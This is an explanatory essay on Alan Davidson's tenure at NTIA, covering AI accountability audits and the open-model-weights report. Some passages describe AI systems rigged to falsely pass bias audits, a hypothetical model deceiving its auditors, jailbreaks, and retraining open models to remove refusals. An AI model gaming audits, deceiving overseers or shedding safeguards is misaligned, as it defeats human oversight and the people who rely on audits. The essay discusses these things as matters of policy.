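# Alan Davidson on trustworthy and open AI as head of NTIA, 2022 to 2025

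## Who is Alan Davidson, and what part did NTIA play in federal AI policy?

Alan Davidson is an American lawyer and technology-policy specialist who headed the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) from January 2022 to January 2025, under President Joe Biden. NTIA is a Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy. In those years it worked mainly on broadband and radio spectrum, but Davidson also spoke for the administration on two questions about artificial intelligence: how to make developers show that their AI systems work as claimed, and whether developers should let anyone download the weights (the internal numbers) of their most powerful models. NTIA had no power to settle either question. It could seek public comment, write a report and make recommendations, so Davidson contributed to AI policy mostly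 by making arguments.

### Career before NTIA

Davidson started out in computing. After a degree in mathematics with computer science at MIT he worked for the consultancy Booz-Allen & Hamilton, where, according to the World Economic Forum's *Alan Davidson*, he helped design information systems for NASA's planned Space Station Freedom. He then took a master's degree in technology and policy at MIT and a law degree at Yale. Biden nominated him on October 28, 2021, and his answers to the *Senate Commerce Committee Nominee Questionnaire, 117th Congress* give the dates of what came after:

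- Center for Democracy and Technology, 1995–2005. Davidson was associate director of this Washington group, which campaigns for civil liberties online.
- Google, 2005–2012. He opened the company's Washington office and ended up running a policy team of more than 60 people across the Americas.
- New America, 2014–2015. He directed the think tank's Open Technology Institute, a 40-person team of engineers and advocates.
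- Commerce Department, 2015–2017. He was its first Director of Digital Economy, under President Obama.
- Mozilla, 2018–2020. He was a vice president at the maker of the Firefox browser, and stayed on as a part-time adviser to the foundation that owns it.

Davidson had argued about technology policy as a campaigner, a corporate lobbyist and an official before he ran NTIA. He listed 13 appearances before Congress between 1999 and 2011, ten for the Center for Democracy and Technology and three for Google. Three of the early ones were about encryption. Others dealt with Carnivore (the FBI's email-interception system), file sharing, smartphone privacy and the governance of Internet domain names, but none of the 13 was about AI.

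### What Davidson said about openness and trust before 2022

Davidson held the views he later applied to AI before he led NTIA, and some of them predate modern AI. In *Policy Impact Assessments*, Morris and Davidson (2003) wrote about the committees of engineers who set the Internet's technical standards. Davidson and John Morris, a colleague, observed that design decisions about the network can have lasting effects on individual rights. They argued that sending public-interest advocates to the engineers' meetings was necessary but not enough. They proposed that standards bodies routinely assess how their designs would affect public policy, and worked out the idea for one such body, the Internet Engineering Task Force. The proposal was for a volunteer standards process rather than a company selling a product, but its basic demand, that builders regularly examine consequences as they build,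 came up again twenty years later when NTIA asked about assessments of AI systems.

Davidson gave a fuller statement on May 29, 2019, when he testified in Ottawa for Mozilla before a committee of lawmakers from several countries (House of Commons of Canada, 2019). He attacked "notice and choice," the model of privacy protection that the industry had relied on for two decades, in which a company discloses what it collects and lets people opt out. He argued that nobody can read all those policies, so the burden has to move from consumers to companies. He wanted a privacy law with clear rules on what companies may collect, strong rights for individuals, and an enforcement agency with real power.

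He was more cautious about harmful content, because he feared that a clumsy response would damage free expression. Mozilla was working on what he called "accountability processes", in which regulators would look at whether a company had adequate procedures for dealing with abuse, rather than judge individual posts. They would expect more of large companies than of small ones. He called transparency a good starting point, and warned that if platforms would not provide it, governments would have to take stronger action. He mentioned AI once, in a list of technologies that would make all of this harder.

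Mozilla's *We believe the internet can be better*, a post about the same hearing, quotes him as wanting an Internet "both innovative and worthy of people's trust". Davidson later defended AI accountability in the same way, as something innovation needs.

The best early source on Davidson's views on openness is *Reimagine Open*, a paper Mozilla published in January 2021 that names him among its project team. It responds to the complaint that the Internet's troubles come from its being too open. The paper argues that the early network was restrained by laws, technical features, and the social pressure of a small community whose members knew one another, but that these restraints did not survive growth from millions of users to billions. Meanwhile, large platforms wrapped open-source software in proprietary layers and still called themselves open. The paper proposes keeping the values of the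 open Internet and building new accountability around them, including regulation, which it describes as "guardrails" that innovation needs if it is to serve people. In an accompanying blog post of the same title, Davidson and Alice Munyua asked whether openness inevitably leads to harm. They thought it did not, provided that accountability caught up.

This evidence calls for some caution because Davidson was speaking for an employer that makes open-source software and markets itself on privacy, and several people contributed to the 2021 paper. But the 2003 proposal, which supports the same conclusion, came from a different employer, before he had worked for any technology company of that kind.

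### The tie to Credo AI

Davidson became an advisor to Credo AI about four months before his nomination. The company sells tools for AI governance, meaning the checks and records an organization keeps on the AI systems it builds or uses. The Senate questionnaire lists the role as "Advisor (June 2021-present)", while Credo AI's *Alan Davidson* page lists him as "Past Policy Advisor" and gives no dates. Asked whether he had agreed to keep any outside affiliation while in office, Davidson answered "None". He added that his consulting firm would be inactive and that he would handle any conflict of interest under an agreement with the Commerce Department's ethics officials.

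The tie matters because a firm like Credo AI stands to gain if government encourages AI assessments, and NTIA under Davidson did encourage them. Neither document gives the pay, if any, or the exact date the role ended. Davidson disclosed the role, which was new when he was nominated, and he was interested in impact assessments and accountability processes before he took it, so the tie is poor evidence that the company shaped his views.

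### What NTIA could do

The *Testimony of Alan Davidson* (2021), which Davidson delivered as a nominee to the Senate Commerce Committee on December 1, set out three priorities: closing the digital divide between people with and without good Internet service, securing access to spectrum, and building a better Internet. It did not mention AI. Davidson did recall wondering, as a student at MIT, whether computers and networks would "concentrate power, or provide opportunity to all", and said such questions had driven his work since. The Senate confirmed him on January 11, 2022, by 60 votes to 31, according to the Benton Institute's *Rosenworcel & Davidson*.

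The following month, Davidson (2022) described the agency to a House subcommittee in *Written Statement of Alan Davidson*. By law, NTIA advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, and its programs and policymaking focus largely on broadband and spectrum. It has direct power in those two fields, where it awards grants, approves the plans of the states that receive them, and manages the federal government's use of spectrum.

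NTIA could not license an AI model, order a test, or fine a developer. Instead, it published a list of questions, took written comments from anyone, and issued a report with recommendations. Congress, the White House and other agencies could then act on the recommendations or ignore them. Davidson, who had called in Ottawa for an empowered enforcement agency to protect privacy, now ran an agency with no enforcement powers over AI.

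AI was also a small part of NTIA's work. The agency had more than 500 employees, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Alan Davidson*. Its largest program, created by the 2021 infrastructure law, was a $42 billion fund for states to extend broadband. Davidson's (2024) *Written Statement of Alan Davidson* reports that all 56 states and territories had submitted proposals for spending their shares by the end of 2023, and that NTIA was running five other broadband and digital-skills programs. The agency was also carrying out a national spectrum strategy with the Defense Department and other agencies. The five-page statement covers AI in two short paragraphs and a list of three points.

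Davidson's biographies also reflect AI's lower priority at NTIA. The Commerce Department's page lists the agency's work under him on the digital divide, spectrum and a better Internet, but not AI. Silicon Flatirons' *Alan Davidson*, written after he left office, adds the promotion of "responsible AI innovation" to the list.

### Executive Order 14110

NTIA opened an inquiry into AI accountability in the spring of 2023. Its second AI assignment came from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, and the Federal Register published as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The order covered topics including weapons risks, immigration, civil rights, workers and the government's own use of AI. Most of it instructed federal agencies to act by set deadlines. President Trump rescinded it on January 20, 2025, as the Congressional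 Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes.

Much of the work fell to the Commerce Department. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Undertake Key Responsibilities*, a press release from the day of the signing, divides it among four agencies:

- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement and standards agency, took the technical work on safety. It was to write guidelines, set up test environments, and develop methods for "red-teaming", in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave.
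- The Bureau of Industry and Security was to collect mandatory reports from companies developing the most advanced models, using the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over industry for national defense.
- NTIA was to study the risks and benefits of publishing model weights.
- The Patent and Trademark Office was to clarify how intellectual-property law applies to AI.

Two days after the signing, Commerce announced the US AI Safety Institute within NIST, which was to lead the government's evaluation of advanced AI systems, as Nextgov reported in *Commerce launches new safe AI center* (2023). NIST was responsible for the laboratory work, the Bureau of Industry and Security for compulsory reporting, and NTIA for the policy question, which it would have to answer largely from public comments and information from other agencies.

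The order's reporting rules affected developers the most. Until Commerce set its own criteria, the rules applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Developers had to report their training plans, the results of their safety tests, and how they protected their models from theft. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second also had to report. A cluster of exactly that capacity, running at full speed, would take about eleven and a half days to reach the 10²⁶ threshold.

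Biden directed the Secretary of Commerce, acting through Davidson's office and in consultation with the Secretary of State, to consult the public and then report to the president with "policy and regulatory recommendations". The report was due within 270 days, by July 26, 2024. NTIA could propose restrictions on open models, but the order gave it no authority to impose them. The order does not explain why NTIA was chosen, though the agency already did this kind of public consultation and reporting.

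### Weights, open weights and dual-use models

The order defines a model weight as a numerical parameter that helps determine a model's outputs. A large language model has billions of them. Training adjusts these numbers until the model performs well, so the finished weights hold most of what the developer paid for. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's permission and alter it by training it further.

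An open-weight model is a model whose weights anyone can download. People often call such models "open source", as Davidson and the Commerce Department did on the day of the signing, but the terms aren't equivalent. A developer may publish a model's weights without its training data and code, so outsiders can use and modify the model but not reproduce it. The order avoids this problem because it uses the phrase "widely available" to describe the weights.

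The order addressed a narrower class, the dual-use foundation model. To qualify, a model must have at least tens of billions of parameters, be trained on broad data, and be usable across a wide range of contexts. Such models generally learn by self-supervision, predicting parts of their own training data without human labels. The model must also perform well, or be easy to modify to do so, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gives three examples: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks by automating the discovery of software flaws; and evading human control through deception.

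This definition covered models even if they had safeguards, so a developer could not escape it by training a model to refuse dangerous requests. That makes sense for open weights in particular, because someone who holds the weights may be able to remove the safeguards, a risk that the order named. The definition also put no number on "high levels of performance" or "serious risk". The 10²⁶ figure was a threshold for reporting and not part of the definition, so whether a given downloadable model counted as dual-use remained a matter of judgment.

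### AI as Internet policy

Davidson presented AI to Congress as part of Internet policy. The *Written Statement of Assistant Secretary Alan Davidson*, which he gave to a House subcommittee on May 23, 2023, covers AI under the heading "Internet Policy", after broadband and spectrum and just before personal privacy. The overall goal was a better Internet, "one that offers privacy, security, openness, and trust". He had closed his Ottawa testimony with a call to build a better Internet, and in his nomination hearing he had tied the phrase to cybersecurity, privacy and free communication. He had been using this framing for years, so it is not surprising that he used the tools of earlier Internet debates to deal with AI.

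By May 15, 2024, Davidson had added "safety" to his list. He told the subcommittee that a better Internet offers "privacy, security, openness, trust and safety". The new word may reflect NTIA's work on online safety more than growing worry about AI, though the open-weights study was under way at the time. NTIA was helping to lead a presidential task force on children's health and safety online, which the statement covers separately, and "trust and safety" is the technology industry's ordinary name for policing abuse on platforms. Davidson still uses the earlier list of four near the end of the same statement, where he asks Congress to renew NTIA's legal authority for the first time in more than 30 years.

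## What did Davidson mean by trustworthy and accountable AI?

Davidson mostly used "trustworthy" to describe an AI system that works as its developer says it does. Accountability was the means of checking the developer's claims and holding someone responsible if they proved false. He also wanted AI systems not to cause harm, which is a separate demand, though he tended to treat the two as one. He made the case in two speeches, one in Pittsburgh in April 2023, when NTIA opened an inquiry into the subject, and one at Yale in March 2024, when it published its recommendations.

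### The Pittsburgh speech

In a speech at the University of Pittsburgh on April 11, 2023, Davidson argued that AI systems are often opaque, so outsiders can find it hard to know whether they perform as claimed (*Remarks of Assistant Secretary Alan Davidson AI Accountability*, 2023). He said people might want to know, for example, whether a system is safe and effective at its stated job, discriminates, respects privacy, or promotes misinformation. He did not say why the developer's own answers are not enough, but his argument depends on the developer knowing more than everyone else and having a product to sell.

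Davidson then compared AI with finance. Investors can't inspect a company's bank accounts, so they rely on an auditor to do it. He suggested that audits, assessments and certifications could do the same for AI and create what NTIA calls "earned trust". He added that finance had needed policy to make this happen, and that policy "may be necessary for AI". He was announcing a request for public comment, so the tentative wording was appropriate.

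To show that the problem was real, Davidson named three harms already under way. Hidden biases in mortgage-approval algorithms had led to higher denial rates for communities of color. Hiring tools that screened applicants for "personality traits" had violated the Americans with Disabilities Act. People had used AI to make deepfakes (fabricated images, audio and video) that deceived the public and hurt individuals.

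These examples don't all support the same remedy. A lender might well claim that its algorithm is fair, and an auditor could test that. But a hiring tool could measure personality traits as advertised and still break the law, so checking the vendor's claim would miss the problem. With a deepfake, the problem is usually how someone uses a tool that works properly. Davidson's written testimony that May addressed both claims and harms, saying that NTIA wanted to verify that AI systems "work as claimed and do not cause harm". Checking that a system works as claimed resembles a financial audit, but checking that it does not cause harm requires someone to decide which harms count and how much of each is too much.

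Davidson concluded his Pittsburgh argument by saying that rules can help innovation. Good guardrails, carefully implemented, he said, show people what good innovation looks like and give developers a safe space to work in. At Yale, he added that developers who could show that their systems work would win the confidence of the public and the market. This is plausible where buyers can't tell a good product from a bad one, since developers then get little reward for being careful. It is less obvious for products that customers can judge by using them.

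Davidson was optimistic, partly because governments were paying attention early. He counted 130 AI bills passed or proposed in the United States in 2021, far more than social media or cloud computing had attracted at a similar stage. NTIA's questions to the public included what certifications a system should have before deployment, what data and access auditors would need, and what testing the public should expect before a developer releases a system "into the wild".

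### From questions to recommendations

NTIA received more than 1,400 comments. While the agency was still working on its report, Davidson said that audits would have a role in AI as they do in finance, according to the Benton Institute's *NTIA wants 'the whole lifecycle of accountability' to assess AI systems*. At the time, he was asking how policymakers could help build the system around those audits, whether through "things that we fund" or things they press people to adopt.

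Davidson went further on March 27, 2024, in *Building an Ecosystem for AI Accountability* (2024), a speech at Yale Law School, where he said that the government "ought to require independent audits" of the highest-risk AI systems. He presented NTIA's *AI Accountability Policy Report*, published that day, as a chain in which developers disclose more about their systems, independent evaluators check those disclosures, and those who impose risks on others face consequences. In May 2024 he told Congress that the consequences should follow from "imposing unacceptable risks or making unfounded claims", his clearest acknowledgment that a system can fail in either way.

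One of the claims he mentioned at Yale was that an AI system keeps data private. Suppose a company sells hospitals a program that listens to consultations and writes up the notes, and promises that it keeps patients' data private. (The product is hypothetical, and so are the details of the checks.)

1. **Transparency.** "Private" is too vague to test, so the company first has to say what it means. It discloses what the program records, where the recordings go, who can open them, when it deletes them, and whether it trains later models on them.
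2. **Independent evaluation.** An outside auditor compares these statements with the company's storage and access logs. The auditor might also feed in invented patients with distinctive details, wait until the deletion date, and then look for those details in the company's files and try to draw them out of the model.
3. **Consequences.** If the invented patients turn up, the company has broken its promise and has to answer for it. Without this link the audit would produce an embarrassing document and perhaps nothing else.

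Each link depends on the one before. An auditor can't check a promise unless the company made it precise, and a regulator can't punish a breach that nobody can detect. But the chain doesn't ensure that the promise itself is strong. If the company had promised only to keep recordings "in line with industry practice", it could pass the audit with much weaker protection.

The hospital program might need an audit under the examples Davidson gave at Yale, which were systems that directly affect physical safety or health. Communications Daily's *NTIA's Davidson Seeks Federal Audits of 'High-Risk' AI Systems* describes the report's category as systems that affect rights and safety, which is wider. The difference matters for his Pittsburgh examples, because a mortgage algorithm affects people's rights but hardly their physical safety.

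The day before the report came out, Davidson also told reporters that companies should be liable if they fail to honor their terms of service. For a second comparison, he cited Energy Star, the federal label for energy-efficient appliances, as an example of government helping consumers find products they can trust. He said the consequences of AI "can't just be the consumer's responsibility" and that developers and deployers had to share it. In Ottawa in 2019, he had said much the same about privacy.

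### Does the audit comparison hold?

Davidson said at Yale that financial audits work because accountants broadly agree on how to keep and check a company's books, and because there is a system for accrediting auditors and holding them responsible. He said this was the kind of system "we need to build for AI", conceding that AI did not yet have agreed standards or accredited auditors. The harder question is whether people can build such a system for AI.

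The comparison between AI audits and financial audits is open to doubt. Two competent auditors should arrive at the same figure for a company's cash, but whether a lending model is biased depends on the measure. An auditor could test whether the model approves different groups at the same rate, or whether it makes mistakes about them at the same rate, and a model can pass one test and fail the other. Somebody has to choose the test before the audit can begin, and that choice is partly political. The comparison with Energy Star has the same weakness, since a laboratory can measure how much electricity a refrigerator uses.

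Financial audits are also an imperfect model for checking AI systems before deployment. Davidson told a House subcommittee in May 2023 that auditors check a company's books "after the fact". That works for a mortgage algorithm that has already made a year of decisions. But NTIA had also asked what certifications systems should have before deployment, when an auditor has no record to examine and, like a drug regulator, must predict what will happen once people use the product.

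Deborah Raji, a computer scientist at Berkeley and a Mozilla Foundation fellow, raised a different difficulty on the panel that followed Davidson's Pittsburgh speech. According to Rai, in *Biden administration official talks AI accountability procedures at Pitt panel*, Raji said that people can manipulate AI systems so that they falsely pass tests for discrimination, and that a hiring algorithm can hide its discriminatory elements. Raji did not oppose audits, which she described as a way to measure a released model against what people expect of it. But her criticism matters for how audits are done, because a vendor that knows the test can tune its product to pass, and the audit may then certify a bad system. Raji also thought a more basic question than fairness was whether products sold as AI do what their sellers claim at all.

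Davidson's general answer to such gaps was that the ecosystem had to be built. He told reporters that a strong auditing mechanism would take "years" but that "we have to get started soon". The history of financial auditing gives this view some support. Companies have falsified their accounts too, and governments responded by tightening the rules for auditors rather than giving up on audits. But that history also suggests that quick results are unlikely. Congress created a board to oversee the auditors of public companies only in 2002, after the Enron scandal, nearly seventy years after it first required such companies to publish audited accounts. Davidson's answer also leaves open which measure of bias to use.

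Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, objected to the cost. On the day the report came out, he warned NTIA against framing rules for systems that had not yet reached the market. He said that regulators in the United States and abroad were each proposing slightly different guardrails, and that only companies above a certain size could afford the lawyers to deal with them all. His objection contradicts Davidson's claim that guardrails help innovation, since they may help large firms and shut out small ones. Requiring audits only for the highest-risk systems would limit the damage, except to small companies that make those systems. But David Robinson, OpenAI's head of policy planning, said at the Yale event that widely used AI models need a regulatory framework, as nuclear reactors and home appliances do, and wanted disclosure standards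 to come first.

Audits also raise a concern about speech. One of Davidson's four questions in Pittsburgh was whether AI systems promote "misinformation, disinformation, or other misleading content", and he named disinformation as a risk again at Yale. Conservatives who object to federal pressure on social-media companies over misinformation can make the same complaint about auditing AI systems for it. An auditor needs a standard for what is false or misleading to judge whether a chatbot spreads misinformation. If the government requires the audit and approves the standard, it gains influence over what chatbots may tell people, even if no official orders a particular answer removed.

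The objection is strong against audits for misinformation but weak against most of the other audits Davidson had in mind. Checking whether a program deletes patients' records does not involve anyone's opinions. For harmful content online, Davidson had wanted regulators to examine a company's procedures rather than individual posts. An AI audit could similarly check whether a developer has a process for handling complaints about false answers, but he did not say in either speech that it should.

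### What Davidson told Congress

Davidson brought the argument to a House subcommittee on May 23, 2023, six weeks after Pittsburgh. Only three of the 28 members who questioned him at the three-hour hearing asked about AI. The rest asked mostly about broadband and spectrum, according to the official transcript, the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Oversight and Reauthorization of the National Telecommunications and Information Administration* (2024).

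Yvette Clarke, a New York Democrat, had written an Algorithmic Accountability Act to protect people against bias in automated decisions. She asked how NTIA and the rest of the Commerce Department were making sure the government had one approach to AI. Davidson described a comprehensive effort across the administration, in which NTIA had "a very specific role" of finding out how to make AI systems more accountable and what government could do to reinforce that. He didn't explain who was coordinating the effort or how.

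Anna Eshoo of California, a Democrat who co-chaired the bipartisan AI caucus, asked when Congress would see the comments NTIA had requested. Davidson said they were due on June 12 and that his staff would share them with Congress and the public after a quick filter for "dirty words."

Near the end, Davidson told Kat Cammack, a Florida Republican, that NTIA's part was to help make AI systems trustworthy, in the sense that "they actually do what they say they are going to do", and compared this to auditing a company's books. Cammack then asked for his number one concern about AI in telecommunications. He said safety would probably be a big one in the long run, along with security and the loss of jobs. In the short term he worried about bias, which was already affecting particular communities, and about what data AI systems collect and use.

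When Davidson returned to the subcommittee on December 5, 2023, President Biden's executive order had moved AI up the agenda. In *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery* (2023), Doris Matsui, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, listed AI among NTIA's opportunities, along with broadband, spectrum and cybersecurity. In his written statement, Davidson repeated the basic question of whether AI systems behave as claimed and promised the accountability report by the end of March. NTIA met that deadline with four days to spare. He also wrote that the project began "early this year". Speaking later at Yale, he said it had begun more than 18 months before then, when ChatGPT was not yet a household name, which would mean the autumn of 2022 at the latest. He may have been counting internal work before the public inquiry, but the later account makes NTIA look more farsighted.

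The report was finished by the House hearing on May 15, 2024, and Davidson's written statement summarizes its recommendations. According to Communications Daily's *House Hearing Blasts NTIA's Davidson on BEAD 'Rate Regulation'* (2024), Republicans repeatedly accused him of regulating prices through the low-cost plans that NTIA required in its broadband program, and he denied it.

### The AI Accountability Act

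One of the 18 draft bills before the subcommittee in May 2023, the AI Accountability Act (H.R. 3369), would have written NTIA's inquiry into law. Josh Harder of California and Robin Kelly of Illinois, both Democrats, had introduced it a week earlier. It would have required the head of NTIA to study accountability measures for AI, hold public meetings, and report to Congress with recommendations within 18 months. MeriTalk reported that the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the bill 50 to 0 on July 27, 2023.

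The vote is weaker evidence of support for Davidson's position than it appears. The members agreed that NTIA should study audits, which it was already doing, but the bill would not have required any developer to undergo one.

Before the vote, the committee adopted an amendment from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican whom LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Act* (2023) lists as a sponsor of the bill. The amendment directed NTIA to analyze how people use and define "trustworthy" in discussing AI, and how it relates to terms such as "responsible" and "human-centric". This was a fair request, because the bill was about measures to show that AI systems are trustworthy, and Davidson himself used the word sometimes for a system that does what its developer claims and sometimes for one that does no harm.

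The committee sent the bill to the full House on October 25, 2023, where it joined the calendar of bills awaiting a vote. Congress Docket's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Act* (2023) lists no later action, so the bill died when that Congress ended in January 2025. Harder and Kelly tried again on February 27, 2025, with H.R. 1694. U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Act* (2025) keeps Obernolte's questions. They were needed because the bill defines an accountability measure as a mechanism, such as an audit, "designed to provide assurance that a system is trustworthy", but leaves NTIA to find out what "trustworthy" means.

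Obernolte did not co-sponsor the new version, which had no Republican backers. As of June 2026, the American Institute of Physics's bill tracker, *AI Accountability Act of 2025* (2025), showed no action on the bill since its introduction. More than two years after Davidson said work on auditing had to start soon, Congress had not passed even this request for a study. That same month the House Science Committee did vote 29 to 0 for an AI Security and Innovation Act meant to promote "secure, resilient, and trustworthy" AI, but the committee's summary of the bill does not mention audits.

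### Present harms and existential risk

In December 2023, Davidson told Axios that he was largely focused on problems such as bias, security and trust, rather than the risk that AI could destroy humanity. He added that addressing those problems could help prevent that outcome (*Biden team wades into open source AI controversy*, 2023).

Davidson's view of which harms were already present changed over time. He treated security as a long-term concern when he answered Cammack in May 2023, but by December he included it among the present ones. At Yale he said that concerns about safety, security, privacy, discrimination, disinformation and the effect on the labor market were "not hypothetical, long-term risks" but existed already. Ten months earlier he had described three of those six as long-term. He had been especially relaxed about jobs. At the Pittsburgh event he said it was too early to know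 the effect on them, recalled predictions that calculators would put people out of work, and expected humans to remain better than machines at many things "for a long time to come".

Axios does not report why he thought that work on present harms would help with existential risk. A reasonable argument is that both call for many of the same measures. Whether the worry is a biased lending model or one that could help somebody make a weapon, government would want disclosure from developers about what they have built, testing by outsiders with the necessary skill and access, and legal power to act on bad results. A country that had audited hospital software for some years would also be better prepared to examine more dangerous systems than a country with no auditing experience.

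But the audit model limits this help. An auditor can find bias in a mortgage algorithm by going through thousands of past decisions, and the lender can then correct it. Auditors have no such record of catastrophes to learn from, and correction may come too late. Liability also deters less, since no company could pay for the damage. Raji warned about rigged audits, in which people had manipulated systems to pass. A model capable of the deception that Executive Order 14110 warned of could itself deceive an audit without its developer knowing, and an auditor who relied on the developer's disclosures would not find out either.

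## What did Davidson mean by openness in AI?

Davidson used "openness" in AI mainly to mean that people outside the company that built a model could obtain, run and change it. He thought of openness as a matter of degree, but the decision that mattered for policy was whether to publish a model's weights. Davidson began NTIA's study of that question in December 2023 without a stated view. By July 2024 he was recommending that the government leave open weights unrestricted for now and watch for evidence that could change that recommendation.

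### From "either-or" to a gradient

Davidson's first statements on open-source AI acknowledged both its risks and its benefits. On December 5, 2023, he told a House subcommittee that open-source systems "pose unique risks" but could also "unleash innovation" by putting tools in the hands of startups, scientists and the public. The following week he told Axios that NTIA was "not trying to prejudge it one way or the other".

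On December 13 he opened NTIA's public consultation with a speech at the Center for Democracy and Technology, his old employer, published as *Remarks of Assistant Secretary Alan Davidson on Open Artificial Intelligence Models* (2023). He recalled hearing a venture capitalist say, "You don't open source the Manhattan Project." Davidson thought this might be extreme, but accepted that releasing the most advanced models without safeguards was a real worry. He also worried about a few companies controlling access to the most important models, and said closed systems had held back experimentation in the past. He concluded that this did "not need to be an either-or debate."

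That is easier to say about policy in general than about a particular model, whose weights are either public or not. Davidson came closer to an answer in *National Security and Open Weight Models*, a speech on March 21, 2024, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. He said that people had told NTIA to think of a "gradient of openness". A developer can let the public use a model only through a website, give the weights to vetted researchers, widen access in stages, or publish everything, including the training data. The developer can narrow access again at any point until the weights are public, but not after that.

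Davidson also warned at CSIS that open release could make it harder to hold people accountable for using a model to do harm. He did not connect this warning to his Yale speech six days later, but it bears on the chain of accountability he set out there. Open weights make independent evaluation easier, because outsiders can test a model without the developer's permission, but they make consequences harder to impose, because the developer can no longer see who is using the model or cut anyone off.

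### Marginal risk

At CSIS, Davidson said that government should measure the risks of open-weight models against those that already exist from closed models and widely available information, an approach known as marginal risk. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (July 30, 2024), NTIA's report to the president, turned this idea into a test. A risk counts only if it is greater with open weights than with closed ones, greater than with search engines and other existing technology, and greater than with the open models that people have already downloaded.

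Suppose an untrained person wants to make a dangerous pathogen, and the work takes ten steps. (The numbers are invented.)

- **Search engine.** Published papers and textbooks get the person through four steps.
- **Closed model.** The model refuses to help, so the person is still at four. With a trick that gets around the refusal, known as a jailbreak, the person might reach five, though the company can watch for such requests and close the account.
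- **Open-weight model.** The person downloads the model, trains it to stop refusing, and reaches six with nobody watching.

Publishing the weights adds one step if jailbreaking is easy and two if the company reliably prevents it. The first four steps don't count, because people could still find them on the Internet if open weights were banned. If another downloadable model already gets people to step six, publishing this one adds nothing. Stanford HAI (2024), a university AI institute, advised NTIA to also count existing defenses when assessing marginal risk. For example, if the companies that sell genetic material screen their customers, the person may be stuck at step seven whatever information the model provides.

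The test has a weakness when models improve gradually. If each new open model helps with one more step than the last, no single release looks alarming, yet four releases later the person can finish all ten steps. NTIA rejected the crudest version of the test's reasoning, writing that it isn't wise to distribute an unsafe model just because equally unsafe ones exist. A better protection would be to limit what people can do with open models in total, whatever the latest one adds.

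The evidence available in 2024 suggested that the difference was small. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to NTIA RFC on Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), several small studies had compared people who used a language model to plan a biological attack with people who used only a search engine. Those with the model did not do significantly better, even in one study where researchers had removed its safeguards. NTIA concluded that no model then available, open or closed, gave more help with such weapons than the Internet did. It added that a would-be attacker also needs equipment and laboratory skill.

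NTIA did find a clear increase in marginal risk from sexual images of children and of adults who had not consented. Open models had made these images easy to produce in volumes that overwhelmed the police and online platforms. But one of the models involved, Stable Diffusion 1.5, has 860 million parameters, far too few to count as a dual-use model under the executive order, so restricting the weights of dual-use models would not have affected it. Davidson had said he was mostly concerned with present harms, but the best-documented one fell outside the question Biden had asked him to answer.

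NTIA applied the same test to benefits. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patients' data to anyone, and a startup can build on one without paying to train its own. The agency doubted that open weights would do much for competition among developers of the most advanced models, since training still costs too much. It expected the gains in competition to come among companies that build products on top of open models. Microsoft (2026), which earns money when customers run models on its cloud, still made the argument about access and competition in an August 2026 industry letter.

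### Monitor, not mandate

When the report was released, Davidson told Axios that NTIA had adopted a "monitor, but not mandate approach". The title of NTIA's *FACT SHEET* (2024) more exactly describes the agency as calling for monitoring but "not mandating restrictions". The report did recommend that the government require audits of certain closed models where it had the legal authority. When Axios asked whether monitoring would need compulsory reporting, Davidson said the report did not impose any, but added, "It may ultimately be that we need to have requirements in place."

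The report divides the work into three steps:

1. **Collect evidence.** Government studies what models can do and how people use them. It pays special attention to closed models, because open ones are likely to match them within months or years. It keeps a list of risks, with warning signs and a threshold for each, and decides which models need testing before anyone publishes their weights.
2. **Evaluate it.** Officials compare the warning signs with the thresholds. They also estimate the "policymaking runway", the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open model matching it.
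3. **Act on it.** If the marginal risks substantially outweigh the benefits, government can restrict a class of models. It can also act elsewhere, for instance by controlling laboratory materials or improving the filters that catch fraudulent email.

NTIA set no threshold that would trigger a restriction. To show how a decision might work, an appendix includes a grid that compares how much education people need to make a weapon with a model's help and how easily they can buy the materials. NTIA warned that it was not proposing the grid's thresholds. Under the grid, if someone with a master's degree could make the weapon using materials from a specialty supplier that faces no legal restrictions, government should consider restricting either the models or the materials. If the supplier were heavily regulated, government would do nothing. An advantage of the grid is that it measures what people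 can do in total, so a series of small improvements would still count.

NTIA had a reason to be wary of fixed numerical thresholds. It pointed out that Meta's Llama 3 8B, which was too small to meet the executive order's definition, outperformed the company's older Llama 2 70B on several benchmarks with about a ninth of the parameters. That is an argument against thresholds based on parameter counts, but government could have based one on what a model enables people to do, such as whether novices in a controlled trial complete a dangerous task more often with the model than without it. Without any threshold, developers could not know in advance which releases would lead to restrictions, and officials who preferred not to act could always ask for more evidence.

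The plan also required abilities that the government lacked, and NTIA admitted that it could not yet monitor many of the risks or respond to them effectively. Davidson told Axios that the capabilities "could be stood up fairly quickly", with researchers and industry doing a fair amount of the work and government focusing on evaluation. In March he had said that a strong system of AI auditing would take years. Monitoring a handful of leading models is a smaller job than building an auditing profession, but much of the evidence was supposed to come from audits.

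### Can the policy rest on something nobody can measure?

Davidson acknowledged to Axios that some people thought the risks of open models were very high. But he said the government lacked "the capability today to really measure the marginal risk," and gave this as the reason for monitoring rather than mandating.

If nobody can measure the risk, that alone doesn't favor openness, because a cautious government could just as well hold back releases until somebody can. A government can also lift a mistaken restriction a year later, but it can't collect the copies of a model it wrongly allowed to be released. The French company Mistral, for example, published one of its models, Mixtral 8x7b, through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed so that no single party controls it.

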